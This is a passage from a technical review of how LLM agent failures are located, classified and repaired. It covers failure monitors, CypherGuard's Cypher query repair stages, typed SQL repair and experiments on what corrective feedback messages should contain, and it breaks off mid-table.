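Raj and colleagues argue that models do badly on long logs because they settle on a plausible cause before reading enough. TRAIL's logs have a median length of 100,000 tokens, but Claude Opus 4.8 read only about 20,000 before giving its first answer. After three more prompts to challenge that answer and look for unread evidence, it had read 24,000 tokens in total, and its score for naming error types had risen from 0.482 to 0.543. GPT-5.5's joint accuracy on TRAIL rose from 14.3% to the 20.7% in the table. Stronger models didn't necessarily do better with this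 method. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.498 on error types, slightly below the cheaper Sonnet 5.

The extra prompts lowered accuracy on short logs, where the first reading had already covered nearly everything. GPT-5.5's accuracy on Who&When fell from 51.6% to 43.7%. When there is nothing new to read, the model can only review its own answer in another round, and it may abandon a correct one.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmarks. Raj and colleagues suspect that the error categories overlap, and people make mistakes when they label very long logs.

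### Catching a failure during the run

All of these diagnoses come after the run, when the log also shows what each mistake led to. A program that watches a live run can use only the steps taken so far. In the sales example, it would have to check the file's year against the question at step 2, or compare the number of stores with the number of totals at step 4. ERASER does something similar on a small scale when it uses its memory to infer that an empty result came from a skipped lookup.

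Zhao and colleagues tested how early in a run failure can be predicted. They used various methods to score the risk of failure from the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a run, or all of it. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 376 coding runs, a method that used the links between steps scored 0.742 after the first quarter.

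This result is weaker evidence of useful early warning than it looks, because a model given only the size of the run so far scored 0.794, and adding the links made no measurable difference. Failed runs in this collection were shorter than successful ones, so a quarter of a failed run was also shorter, and its size partly revealed the outcome. A live monitor can't use this clue, because the run's final length isn't known yet. On 660 customer-service runs, where length revealed little about the outcome, no method reached 0.70 even with the complete log.

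*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares two kinds of live detector, mainly on small open models. The first is a statistical monitor that learns what successful runs look like from features such as each step's text and tool calls. It raises an alarm when deviations from that pattern add up, and it takes less than a millisecond per step. The second is a set of fixed checks. One recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required.

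| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 correct runs |
| Recalculated totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a later set of 120 runs is the fairer test. In those runs, the two checks together caught 93% of the failures, again with no false alarms. Neither check can catch an error early, because a total is available to check only when the agent is about to answer. A third check examines the format of tool results as soon as they arrive. It caught 46% of deliberately corrupted results, nearly always within one step, and flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs.

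The monitor can in principle react earlier, but it needs several steps of odd behaviour as evidence. In a collection of runs from another project, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the mistake, and the monitor caught fewer than 5% of failures overall. It also has to learn each model's normal behaviour separately. After training on one model's runs, it raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs.

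### Restarting from the faulty step

Once a program has located the origin, it can return the agent to that point and explain the mistake. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, built a system called AgentDebug to do this. The error classes in *AgentDebug* correspond to five parts of an agent's work:

- memory, meaning what the agent retains from earlier steps
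- reflection, such as misjudging how much of the task is done
- planning, such as ignoring a constraint or choosing an impossible action
- action, such as a wrong format or parameter
- system, such as a failed tool or a limit on the number of steps

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes how AgentDebug finds the step that caused the failure, then restarts the agent there with feedback about that error. The sales agent would go back to step 2 with a message that the question concerns 2025 but the file covers 2024. Zhu and colleagues report improvements of 17% in finding the step, 24% in getting the whole diagnosis right and up to 26% in task success. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Its diagnosing agent compares screenshots from before and after each suspicious action.

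Part of any such gain may come just from trying again. Dubey measured this part separately on 55 failed runs. Returning to an earlier step and retrying without feedback fixed 16% of them, while retrying from an earlier step with the failed check named fixed 45%. Across all 120 tasks, retrying with this feedback raised success from 52% to 73%. It didn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones, because the checks hadn't flagged any correct answers.

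Dubey's program, however, always returns to the last step where the agent gathered facts, without looking for the error's origin. In the sales run that would be step 4, where the agent loaded the store list, so the agent would still be using the wrong sales file.

Misidentifying the step where an error began matters less when the run is already known to have failed, because there is no correct answer to lose. It still matters whether the chosen step is too early or too late. If the agent restarts a few steps too early, it repeats some work but gets another chance at the faulty step, although feedback about the wrong step may not stop it from making the same mistake. If it restarts too late, the mistake is already in its context. Scores that count any answer within one or three steps as correct don't distinguish between early and late answers.

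## Naming the error type and choosing a repair

After a program finds the faulty step, it still has to choose a repair. Error types are useful when they help with that choice, so two failures belong in different types only if they need different repairs. Suppose an airline agent fails to change a booking. *Aegis* separates two possible errors. The agent may have misjudged whether the airline's rules allow the change, or it may have judged correctly and then made the change wrongly. A program that checks the rules would help only with the first error.

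*Aegis* sorts agents' failures into six types and proposes changes to the agents' tools to prevent five of them. If agents rank flights wrongly, for example, a tool can do the ranking. The sixth type, failing to follow the user's instructions, has no such remedy, so a developer who sees many of these failures knows to work on something other than the tools.

Researchers have built other taxonomies mainly to describe failures afterwards. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) remark that such taxonomies "describe failures more than they prevent them". *Diagnosing with Insights*, for example, has ten types, grouped by whether the failure appears in the agent's reasoning, control flow or actions. One type, "execution failure", covers any runtime error, including both timeouts, which a retry may fix, and missing permissions, which it won't. Other types do point to different repairs.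 If information is missing from the model's input, the agent has to fetch it, but if the model overlooked information already there, a reminder may be enough.

### CypherGuard's three stages

Chen, Ozsoy and colleagues (2026), in *CypherGuard*, sort mistakes in Cypher queries into eight families, which they divide further into 32 error codes. Each family has a main safeguard:

| Family | Example of a mistake | Main safeguard |
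|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `(p:Person]` | Rewrite by the model |
| Direction | An arrow from a person to a film instead of the reverse | Correcting or reversing arrows |
| Schema | `Film` where the schema has `Movie` | Fixes based on the schema |
| Entity | "lincoln" for "Lincoln" | Looking up stored values |
| Pattern | A missing link in a path | Rules in the drafting prompt |
| Aggregation | Counting rows instead of distinct people | Rules in the drafting prompt |
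| Filter | "More than 100" for "at least 100" | Rules in the drafting prompt |
| Return | Returning a whole record instead of a name | Rules in the drafting prompt |

Queries with an aggregation, filter or return mistake usually still produce a result, so CypherGuard tries to prevent these mistakes when the model drafts the query. The drafting prompt contains 14 rules, the three most similar training questions with their correct queries, and general query skeletons.

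Chen and colleagues derived the rules from real failures. They had gpt-5.4-mini answer a varied selection of training questions, then gave the failed queries and the correct ones to Claude Opus 4.8, with instructions to write one rule per cause and to merge two causes if a single instruction would prevent both. One rule covers questions such as which films share a director with a given film. If a model uses separate variables for the two films' directors, nothing requires them to be the same person, and the query returns every film with a director. The rule is to use a single variable for both. No rule may mention names from the training databases, so that the rules can work on new databases.

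In the second stage, a program makes up to three kinds of fix without calling a model:

1. It replaces a relationship that isn't in the schema with the first one listed between the same two labels, such as `hasGenre` for `inGenre`.
2. It reverses an arrow if the schema allows only the other direction.
3. It adds an arrow to an undirected pattern if the database stores that relationship in both directions.

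With the first fix, the program has to guess which relationship to use when several connect the same labels. For example, a film may be linked to one person as its director and to another as an actor. If the program picks the wrong relationship, the query returns the wrong people with no sign of a problem.

The third stage, the execution loop, runs the query and accepts it if it returns any rows. Otherwise the loop makes up to three rounds of repairs:

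1. If the result was empty, the program reverses every arrow and runs the query again. It keeps the reversed version if that returns rows.
2. If the result is still empty, the program looks up as many as three of the query's names or other values in the database.
3. The model receives the question, the failed query, any error message or lookup notes, and the list of 32 codes. It names one code, states the cause in a sentence and rewrites the query.

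If the query raised an error, the loop goes straight to the third step. The next round then runs the rewritten query.

Reversing the arrows can turn a correct empty result into a wrong answer. The second stage has already corrected arrows that can point only one way, so reversal matters mostly for relationships between entities of the same type, such as parents and children. If a user asks for the children of someone who has none on record, the correct query returns nothing. The reversed query returns the person's parents, and CypherGuard would keep it.

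The loop can stop before the third round for two reasons. If the model returns no rewrite, or one that has already appeared in the loop, the program keeps the current query. If the model assigns the same code twice in a row, the program returns the newest rewrite without running it. Chen and colleagues reason that although the diagnosis has repeated, the rewrite is new and replaces a query that has already failed. A repeated code may well mean that the model can't come up with another diagnosis, but the query could also have had two mistakes of the same type, such as two misspelled names.

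CypherGuard's codes have a smaller role than ERASER's triggers, which select the guidance the model receives. CypherGuard's model names the code and writes the new query in the same reply, so the code can improve the rewrite only if naming it helps the model think. The program uses the code only to decide when to stop.

### A missing name and a doubled count

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for films from the United States, but the database stores the country under a longer name:

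| What the program does | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs the query with `{name: 'United States'}` | No rows |
| Reverses the arrows and runs it again | No rows |
| Looks for that exact name | No match |
| Looks for stored names that contain "United" | "United States of America" |
| Tells the model to copy the stored name exactly | A corrected query |

The empty result shows only that something may be wrong, while the lookup supplies the spelling the model needs. But the lookup only compares text. If the query had used "USA", no part of the stored name would have matched, and the program would have prompted the model to reconsider the property or label, although both were right. The lookup also returns at most three names, so it could leave out the correct one if many names share a common word.

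If the user instead asked how many films came from the United States, the misspelled query would return a count of zero. Cypher returns this count as a row containing a 0, so the loop as published would accept the result.

The other example is a query that returns too large a count. The question is how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with:

```
Doubled  MATCH (:Country {name: 'Germany'})
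               -[:hasDiplomaticRelationWith]-(c:Country)
         RETURN count(c)

Correct  MATCH (:Country {name: 'Germany'})
               -[:hasDiplomaticRelationWith]->(c:Country)
         RETURN count(c)
```

The database stores each relation twice, once from each country. If Germany had three partners, there would be six links. The query without an arrow would count all six, while the query with an arrow would count only the three that start at Germany. Both queries fit the schema and run without an error.

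CypherGuard detects the problem by calculating, before it answers any questions, what share of each such relationship's links also exist in the reverse direction. For diplomatic relations the share is 95.2%, so it treats the relationship as mutual and adds the arrow. The corrected query misses any relation stored only from the other country to Germany, though such one-way links are rare. Counting distinct countries without an arrow would include them and still count every partner once. One of the drafting rules asks for this deduplication, so the first draft may sometimes avoid the error anyway.

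### What CypherGuard's parts contribute

Chen and colleagues compared two models with and without CypherGuard on two sets of questions. Accuracy in per cent:

| Test | Model | Alone | With CypherGuard | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CypherBench, 2,348 questions | gpt-5.4-mini | 63.42 | 88.50 | 25.08 |
| CypherBench, 2,348 questions | claude-sonnet-4.6 | 71.76 | 94.68 | 22.92 |
| Neo4j Text2Cypher, 1,003 questions | gpt-5.4-mini | 47.36 | 56.33 | 8.97 |
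| Neo4j Text2Cypher, 1,003 questions | claude-sonnet-4.6 | 56.63 | 62.51 | 5.88 |

The gains on CypherBench are large enough that the smaller model with CypherGuard beats the larger one without it by 16.7 points. The gains on Text2Cypher are only about a quarter to a third as large, even though Chen and colleagues built new rules and examples from that dataset's training questions. They don't explain the difference. One possibility is that CypherBench's questions follow templates, so the query paired with a similar training question is often nearly the one the model needs.

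The test on Text2Cypher excluded questions whose reference query returned nothing. That is reasonable for checking accuracy, but it leaves no way to measure how often the loop replaces a correct empty result with a wrong one.

They then removed one component at a time on CypherBench with gpt-5.4-mini:

| Component removed | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Execution loop, including lookups | 10.78 |
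| Similar training questions | 6.60 |
| Drafting rules | 4.39 |
| Lookups of stored values | 2.34 |
| Query skeletons | 1.24 |

None of these tests isolates the effect of the error codes. Doing so would require deleting the list of codes from the prompt while keeping the reversals, lookups and rewrites. If lookups account for about 2.3 of the loop's 10.8 points, the other 8.4 or so could come from reversing arrows, retrying with the error message, or the codes. No test removes the second-stage fixes either, so the value of the repair for doubled counts is also unknown.

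The full system still gave 270 wrong answers. About four of its final queries failed to run. Most of the other mistakes were queries that ran but returned the wrong rows, which the execution loop isn't designed to catch.

### Do typed repairs work better than general ones?

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) tests this more directly, though on reasoning problems without tools. Its system sorts errors into three types, each with its own prompt. The model is told to redo a particular step for an arithmetic error, supply the missing reasoning for a gap in the logic, and re-examine the assumption for a doubtful premise. To find errors, the system compares five sampled answers, asks the model how confident it is in each step, and checks whether each step follows from the one before.

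Replacing the prompts specific to each error type with general ones lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 74.2% on 440 problems. The full system corrected 78% of arithmetic errors, 65% of logic gaps and 54% of false premises. But GPT-4 had written the problems to contain exactly these three types of error, so the categories were bound to fit. The type-specific prompts also identify the faulty step, unlike a general prompt such as "check your answer again", so some of the 5.6-point difference may come from knowing where the error is.

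In an example from Wu and colleagues, a correction succeeds despite a doubtful label. A shop takes 20% off a price and then 15% off the reduced price. The model adds the two discounts and gets a total of 35%, but the correct answer is 32%. The system labels this an arithmetic error, although 20 plus 15 is 35 and the mistake is assuming that the discounts can be added. If the model had only been told to redo the calculation, it might have got 35% again. It found the right answer after a message that also explained that the second discount applied to the reduced price.

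Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Why, Where, How*, connect error types to repairs in SQL. Their system, TEG, maps 31 types to four basic edits: replace, remove, insert and restructure. The type also determines which parts of the query the program hides from the model. In one case, the question asks for a school's unabbreviated mailing address, but the query returns an abbreviated street address. The error type is a wrong column, so TEG hides every column:

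```
SELECT [hidden] FROM frpm INNER JOIN schools ON [hidden] = [hidden]
ORDER BY [hidden] DESC LIMIT 1
```

The model then writes a complete new query. It has to work out the correct columns again, but it can't copy the wrong one. Distinguishing between some of the 31 error types makes little difference to the repair. For mistakes in date, maths and text functions, for example, TEG hides the same parts and gives the same instruction, so only the label in the prompt changes.

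Lee and colleagues tested how much the types helped on 110 wrong queries with one error each, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Human-checked error types came with the benchmark:

| Method | Corrected |
|---|---|
| Simple request to correct the query | 30.0% |
| The same request with the correct error type | 28.2% |
| TEG without error types, so with nothing hidden | 38.2% |
| TEG with error types but nothing hidden | 40.9% |
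| Full TEG | 47.3% |

Adding the error type to the simple request didn't improve the results. In TEG, adding error types produced three more correct queries, and hiding the suspect parts of the query produced another seven. Lee and colleagues caution that hiding those parts can also change the edit instruction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding them.

A stronger model seems to need less of this structure. With Claude Opus 4.8 and the correct types, TEG fixed 72.7% of the queries. A version of ErrorLLM, which gives the model the full query and an analysis for each error type, fixed 73.6%, one query more. A simple request without types fixed 63.6%, but Opus was not tested with a simple request that included the correct type.

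Most wrong queries in the full collection had more than one error, so a single label often wasn't enough. TEG repairs one error type at a time and applies its rules to the updated query before the next repair. With Qwen2.5-7B, this fixed 37.0% of all 549 queries, compared with 33.2% when the model had to fix all the errors at once.

*ErrorLLM* has a form for each of 12 error types, and a model fills in the relevant one before the repair. The form for a missing table, for instance, has spaces for the current tables and the missing one. Removing the forms lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 64.4%, but removing the step that locates the faulty part of the query lowered it more, to 62.2%.

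*SQL-of-Thought* (Chaturvedi, Chadha and Bindschaedler, 2025) is weaker evidence for typed repair than it first appears. It gave a model a list of 31 error types to help it plan corrections. Removing the correction loop reduced accuracy from 95% to 85% on 100 questions, but the paper didn't test the loop without the list. By the paper's description, the program also started a correction when the result differed from the reference answer, as some early experiments on self-review did.

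### Fixed rules or a model as the classifier

A program can assign an error type with fixed rules or ask a model to do it. The main differences are:

| | Fixed rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Mistakes that a program can check against the schema, the data or earlier steps | Also mistakes of meaning, within the types it knows |
| Upkeep | New rules when tools or schemas change | A new prompt, or new training examples |
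| Cost | Very low per check | At least one model call |
| Wrong labels | Few with conservative rules, but repeated in every similar case | More common and harder to predict |

One of ErrorLLM's fixed rules catches queries that search for a value the column doesn't contain, such as the status "Complete" when the column has only "Completed". But few wrong queries break such rules, and once the trained model was in place, the rules added just 0.26 points to final accuracy. The model had no types for operator or subquery errors, and it scored zero on both in a separate benchmark.

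Upkeep depends on how the developer adds new error types. Writing CypherGuard's drafting rules took one session with a model, and the rules learned from gpt-5.4-mini's mistakes worked unchanged with claude-sonnet-4.6. However, the method needs training questions with correct queries, which a company may not have for its own database. ErrorLLM needs training examples of each error type. Leaving out the examples based on real model mistakes lowered its accuracy by 4.1 points, while leaving out the program-generated ones lowered it by only 1.0, so artificial mistakes are a poor substitute for real ones.

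A classifier can run with little compute. ErrorLLM's small model reads about 1,700 tokens per query but writes fewer than two, and only flagged queries go to a larger model for repair. TEG is slower because it generates and compares several candidates, which takes an average of 43 seconds of model time per query. A version with one candidate took 9 seconds and was equally accurate on queries with a single error, but less accurate on queries with several.

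Developers can also divide the work between rules and models. Of the 15 detectors that Mulian and colleagues list for AgentFixer, four use fixed rules, for example to check whether Python code is valid. The others use a model, including one that judges whether an agent's action matches its stated reasoning.

The harm from a wrong label depends on whether the query contained an error. When Opus 4.8 predicted the types for TEG, its labels exactly matched the benchmark's on only 52.7% of single-error queries, but accuracy fell by just 0.9 to 4.6 points across five set-ups with smaller models. Many of the wrong labels probably led to a similar edit, and the model could also change other parts of the query. All of these queries were known to be wrong, so a wrong label could not lead the model to break a correct query.

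Giving an error type to a correct query does much more damage. ErrorLLM's published rates imply that it fixed about 278 of GPT-4o's wrong queries but also flagged 128 correct ones, about 119 of which then became wrong. An earlier self-review method seems to have spoiled all 126 correct queries it flagged. As with self-review, false alarms do more harm when most of the original queries are right. ErrorLLM added 10.4 points to GPT-4o's accuracy of 55.9%, but only 0.9 points to a stronger system that started at 71.4%.

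## What a corrective message must contain

On GrailQA, ERASER scored 16.8 points higher than a version that passed on the tools' own error messages, but that version may also have lacked much of ERASER's error detection. To isolate the effect of the message, an experiment has to keep the detector, the model and the number of attempts allowed the same and change only the text the model receives after a failure. Three experiments from 2026 come close to this. In a text game, a list of valid commands more than doubled the number of games the models won. On database questions, hints written by a model worked barely better than the database's raw error message. For broken Cypher queries, a short prose explanation worked better than the raw error, but a much longer prompt tailored to the type of error added little more.

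### Four messages for one failure

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, used 50 small text games, each with three rooms, four objects and a goal that takes two steps. The model submits a plan of up to four commands, and their system, VeriHarness, runs it from the start of the game. If a command is invalid, VeriHarness rejects the plan and the model tries again, with at most four calls per game.

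In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. (The program counts from zero and calls it command 1.) Ray and Goyal compared four messages for such a failure:

| Message | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Raw error | "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state" |
| Location record | A JSON record with an error label, the command's position and the rejected text, `open chest` |
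| Full prose | The position, the rejected text and 12 valid commands, in sentences |
| Full record | The location record plus the same 12 commands |

Every retry also included the rejected plan. One of the 12 valid commands was `take spork from type 4 chest`. After receiving the full record, the model planned to go east, examine the chest and use exactly that command, and it won the game.

Games won out of 50, on the first call and after any retries:

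| Message | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 8 → 14 | 6 → 8 |
| Location record | 11 → 18 | 8 → 9 |
| Full prose | 9 → 35 | 6 → 29 |
| Full record | 9 → 36 | 7 → 29 |

Of the games it hadn't won on the first call, Qwen rescued 6 of 42 with the raw error and 26 of 41 with the full prose. The location record did little better than the raw error, probably because it added almost no new information. The raw error already gave the position of the bad command, and the rejected plan was in the prompt.

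Whether the message was prose or a JSON record made little difference to the number of wins. With JSON, though, Qwen needed 130 calls in total instead of 147, and Llama 149 instead of 161.

The list of commands largely stopped Qwen from losing games on invalid commands. With the raw error, 35 of its 36 lost games ended on an invalid command, compared with only 2 of 15 with the full prose. In the other 13, the model presumably wrote a valid plan that didn't reach the goal.

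Extra calls didn't make up for the missing information. On a subset of 15 games, with four, six and eight calls, Qwen won 4 games each time with the raw error, and 11, 11 and 12 with the full record. These runs always used the model's most likely output, so it could easily get stuck on one plan. But when Ray and Goyal added some randomness and ran 20 games three times, the raw error still gave 5 or 6 wins per run, against 13 or 14 for the full prose.

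The size of the effect depends heavily on the game. When the goal takes two steps, a list of 12 commands will often include the winning command, so the message is close to a multiple-choice question. Few real tools can list their valid inputs so briefly, and the experiment didn't include longer lists.

A message also needs a detected failure to report. Ray and Goyal tried the same messages on 15 short programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark. The program ran one visible test per task and kept the full set of tests for the final score. Qwen's first answers all passed the visible tests, so the program never sent a message. One answer failed a hidden test, so the score was 14 out of 15 whichever message the program was set to send.

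Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*. On one set of 11 programming tasks, the visible tests triggered feedback in only 21 of 110 runs, and the feedback led to four repairs.

### Model-written hints and raw database errors

In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026) tested feedback with six models on 2,471 questions about live Neo4j databases. Their system, LAST-CQ, first has the database plan each query without running it, then runs it for a single row. If both checks pass, no further model call is needed. If one fails, a program compares the query's names with the schema, and a model turns any mismatch into hints. For example, one query used `YEAR()`, which exists in SQL but not in Cypher, and the hint named the Cypher equivalent. The correcting model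 receives the hints, the schema and the earlier attempts.

Prokopiou and colleagues then replaced the model-written hints with Neo4j's own error text and changed nothing else. They reran all 1,917 cases, across the six models, in which LAST-CQ had tried to correct a query. The corrected queries returned exactly the reference result in 20.9% of cases with the hints and 19.9% with the raw errors, a difference of about 20 queries. The hints did better with four models, tied with one and did worse with DeepSeek (17.9% against 20.2%).

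Even that small lead may come from the scoring. In 230 of the 1,917 cases, the reference query returned nothing, and the benchmark's text-overlap metric gave a full score to any query that returned something. Without those cases, the overlap score was 0.350 with hints and 0.365 with raw errors.

A small sample can show little difference between two methods even when the true difference is larger. Prokopiou and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference beyond a chosen margin, on the 214 queries with full results for both methods. F1 averaged 0.200 with hints and 0.219 with raw errors. The test ruled out a difference of more than 0.075 in either direction, but narrowly failed to rule out one of more than 0.05 (p = 0.053).

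A margin of 0.075 is wide when the scores themselves are around 0.2. But the two reported p-values, 0.002 for the wider margin and 0.053 for the narrower one, imply a standard error of about 0.019. The 90% interval for the hints' advantage then runs from roughly −0.05 to +0.01, mostly on the side where raw errors do better, so the hints can have helped only slightly, if at all, on these queries. However, the queries come from only two models, and 84 of the 214 are from DeepSeek, the one model that did better with raw errors.

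Both versions in the experiment also kept the schema in the prompt and six fixed hints for empty results, such as ignoring capitalisation or matching only part of a name. The raw-error version therefore still responded differently to an empty result than to a database error. According to the published description, a model writes hints only when a name in the query doesn't match the schema, so the two versions may have sent much the same message after a missing bracket or a runtime error.

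The experiment also had no version that retried without feedback, so we can't tell how much the raw error contributed. Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from detecting the failure and sending the query back for another attempt. They may be right, but confirming it would require the missing version, which they list as a next step.

Prokopiou and colleagues also tested another use of the extra calls. Instead of correcting a query, the program sampled three candidates and kept the first one that returned any results. The overlap score was 10.8% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 11.4% lower for GPT-4o than with a single ordinary answer. This is weaker evidence against sampling than it seems, because the program used the first candidate for 79% to 91% of the questions. The test therefore mostly compared one answer written with more randomness to one written with none. Prokopiou and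 colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of randomness from that of the selection rule.

### When a repaired query is still wrong

LAST-CQ recovered an average of 91.7% of the queries that initially failed across the six models, where a query counts as recovered if its final version returned at least one row. Only about a fifth of the corrected queries matched the reference result exactly.

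Exact match is a strict measure, because a good answer can include an extra column or leave out a minor one. One author therefore read a small sample of 122 corrected queries, without seeing a model judge's ratings, and found 57 (47%) fully correct, 23 partly correct and 42 wrong.

A non-empty result is an especially poor sign of success when the right answer is "none". In the 230 cases whose reference result was empty, the raw-error version returned something 54 times. The fixed hints can encourage such errors. In one example, a query for articles on "new energy technologies" found nothing until the model made the search case-insensitive. That was probably a sensible repair, but a program that keeps loosening a filter until something matches may end up answering a different question.

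### Five prompts for a broken query

CYGNET, the system with the gate that checks Cypher queries before they reach the database, also sends rejected queries to a model for repair. Tomczak compared five prompts for this on 98 broken queries, 24 with syntax errors and 74 with schema errors. Five Google models each had up to three attempts per query. The lengths in the table are for one short query that misspelled the label `Movie`:

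| Prompt | Schema information | Description of the error | Characters | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | Short summary | Neo4j's own text | 492 | 75.1% |
| Prose | Same summary | A paragraph with likely corrections | 652 | 87.6% |
| Truncated schema | As much as a token limit allows | JSON record | – | 81.6% |
| Full schema | Everything | JSON record | 1,830 | 82.7% |
| Category-specific | Parts related to the query | Advice for that category of error, a JSON record and any failed attempts | 8,613 | 89.0% |

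For the misspelled label, the prose prompt states that `Moive` isn't in the schema, suggests `Movie` and lists the other valid labels. The category-specific prompt adds instructions for schema errors in general, such as using the suggested name if there is one strong match. Over the whole test, the prose prompt used about a fifth as many input tokens as the category-specific one, and its repair rate was only 1.4 percentage points lower.

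Those averages depend heavily on one model. Gemma 4 31B repaired 44.9% of the queries with the raw error, 75.5% with prose and 82.7% with the category-specific prompt. Without that model, the average repair rate is 82.7% with the raw error and 90.6% with either prose or the category-specific prompt.

Many of Gemma's failures came from the format of its replies. The program required the corrected query inside a JSON object, and Gemma produced a usable reply for only 53% of the queries with the raw-error prompt, compared with 89% with the longer, category-specific prompt. Among the usable replies, about 85% repaired the query with the raw-error prompt and 93% with the category-specific prompt, a much smaller gap. Tomczak attributes the differences between prompts mainly to how well the models followed the required format.

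The longer prompt could also make results worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fixed only 10 of the 24 syntax errors with it. The model must have fixed at least 15 with the prose prompt, since it failed on only nine queries in total there.

Prokopiou and colleagues cite this comparison in support of their own result. It does support their doubts about elaborate feedback, since prose nearly matched the category-specific prompt. But the prose added likely corrections and valid names to the error message, and it beat the raw error by 12.5 points, or by about 8 with Gemma 4 31B excluded.

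A repair in this test is only a query that passes CYGNET's gate, so it may still answer the wrong question.

### Guidance for the wrong error

Typed guidance rests on the assumption that each type of error needs its own advice. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested this by giving a model advice meant for a different error. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that had to lift or stack cubes. After a failure, a rule assigned one of 14 labels and looked up a short instruction, such as to lift the object after grasping it. The simulator then reset the scene, and the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one.

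They used the same 252 failed programs for each method and allowed five retries:

| Guidance after a failure | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Taken from a different type of failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| The same fixed text every time | 86.1% |
| None, just another attempt | 68.3% |

The guidance helped, but matching it to the error brought no measurable benefit. The uncertainty still leaves room for an advantage of up to about five points. In a separate test on 700 new scenes, a fixed guidance prompt from the very first attempt raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. The share of scenes solved within six attempts was 92.4%, compared with 89.6% for matched guidance after a failure, a difference that could be chance. (The prompt also differed in its general instructions, so the guidance may not account for all of the first-attempt gain.)

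These tasks are narrow, which probably explains much of the result. When an agent only has to grasp a cube and move it, advice for one failure is useful after almost any other. Advice is less transferable when an agent has dozens of tools, since advice about dates doesn't help with a missing file.

The guidance still had to suit the task. In one task, the robot had to hold a nut by its rim, so the instruction to grasp an object at its centre was wrong. Recovery was 82.5% with the guidance and 97.5% without it.

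*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose developers sorted tool errors into six types, such as a missing file or a failed edit, and wrote an instruction for each. The paper reports that this "substantially improved recovery rates" compared with a single message to try again. But "read the file again" contains more information than "try again", so the gain may come from giving any specific advice rather than from matching the advice to the type of error. The comparison also doesn't show whether the instructions work better than the raw error message.

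### Facts the model lacks and can use

The results of the three main experiments are compatible if a corrective message helps mainly by adding facts that the model lacks and can readily use. This is an inference, because no experiment has varied only the information the model already has.

In the invented arena database, a model might ask for `a.seats`, and a checker might report that arenas have no such property. The message could add that arenas do have `name`, `capacity` and `opened`. If the schema isn't in the prompt, this list gives the model the property name it needs, `capacity`. Otherwise, the list repeats what the model could already read in the prompt.

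The table applies this to four comparisons of a plain message with a fuller one. The gains use different measures, so only their rough size is comparable:

| Experiment | Already in the prompt | What the fuller message added | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and Goyal, full prose | Rejected plan, position of the bad command | Valid commands | 42 with both models |
| Tomczak, prose | Schema summary, database error | Likely corrections and valid names | 12.5, partly from better-formed replies |
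| Prokopiou and colleagues, hints | Schema, earlier attempts, database error | A model's advice on the mismatch | 1.0 |
| Liang and colleagues, structured feedback | Failed program | A selection of the failing tests, security first, instead of all the logs | About 0 |

In Liang and colleagues' comparison, structured feedback did better than raw test logs in 6 pairs and worse in 6, and 453 pairs tied. At least 89 of those ties are uninformative because the first draft had passed every visible test, so neither version sent a message. Where both versions sent one, the logs evidently contained the information the models needed.

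ERASER fits the same explanation. In Huang and colleagues' example of its most frequent message, the model tries to look up an entity that doesn't exist in the run, and the message suggests two lookups that would work. These are valid alternatives, much like the commands in the text game.

Replacing ERASER with the tools' own messages probably removed both these alternatives and some of the error detection. That would explain why the gap was so much larger than in LAST-CQ, which kept its detector and schema in both versions. Huang and colleagues didn't test a version of QueryAgent with the same triggers but a message saying only "this step failed", which would separate the two effects.

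Adding the correct error type to a simple request to repair SQL didn't help, possibly because a label such as "wrong column" doesn't identify the right column.

In the robot experiment, the prompt already told the model to grasp an object at its centre, yet a short reminder still helped after a failure. A small model can evidently overlook instructions in its prompt. But repeating the existing rules for the robot's functions gave 61.1% recovery, compared with 68.3% when the model tried again with no message, so the reminder has to pick out something relevant to the task.

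Precise new facts about a fault can also be of limited use when fixing it tends to cause another. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) tested models that repair plans on a grid. The models solved 35.4% of the puzzles when told the error type and the exact cells where the plan failed, 36.1% when told only whether the plan had worked, and 36.5% with five fresh attempts. They did slightly better with pictures of the failure, at 39.6%. After seeing the pictures, they removed the reported fault in 175 of 417 first revisions, but 132 of those 175 plans then failed somewhere else.

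### What changes with a stronger model

A failing test gives the model a new fact, but the model has to work out what that fact implies for its program. Small models seem to be poor at this. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short programming tasks, with up to eight retries. Some retries included only the original task. Others showed the failed program with a bare notice that it was wrong, or with the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. The table gives the share of tasks solved:

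| Model size | No feedback | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|
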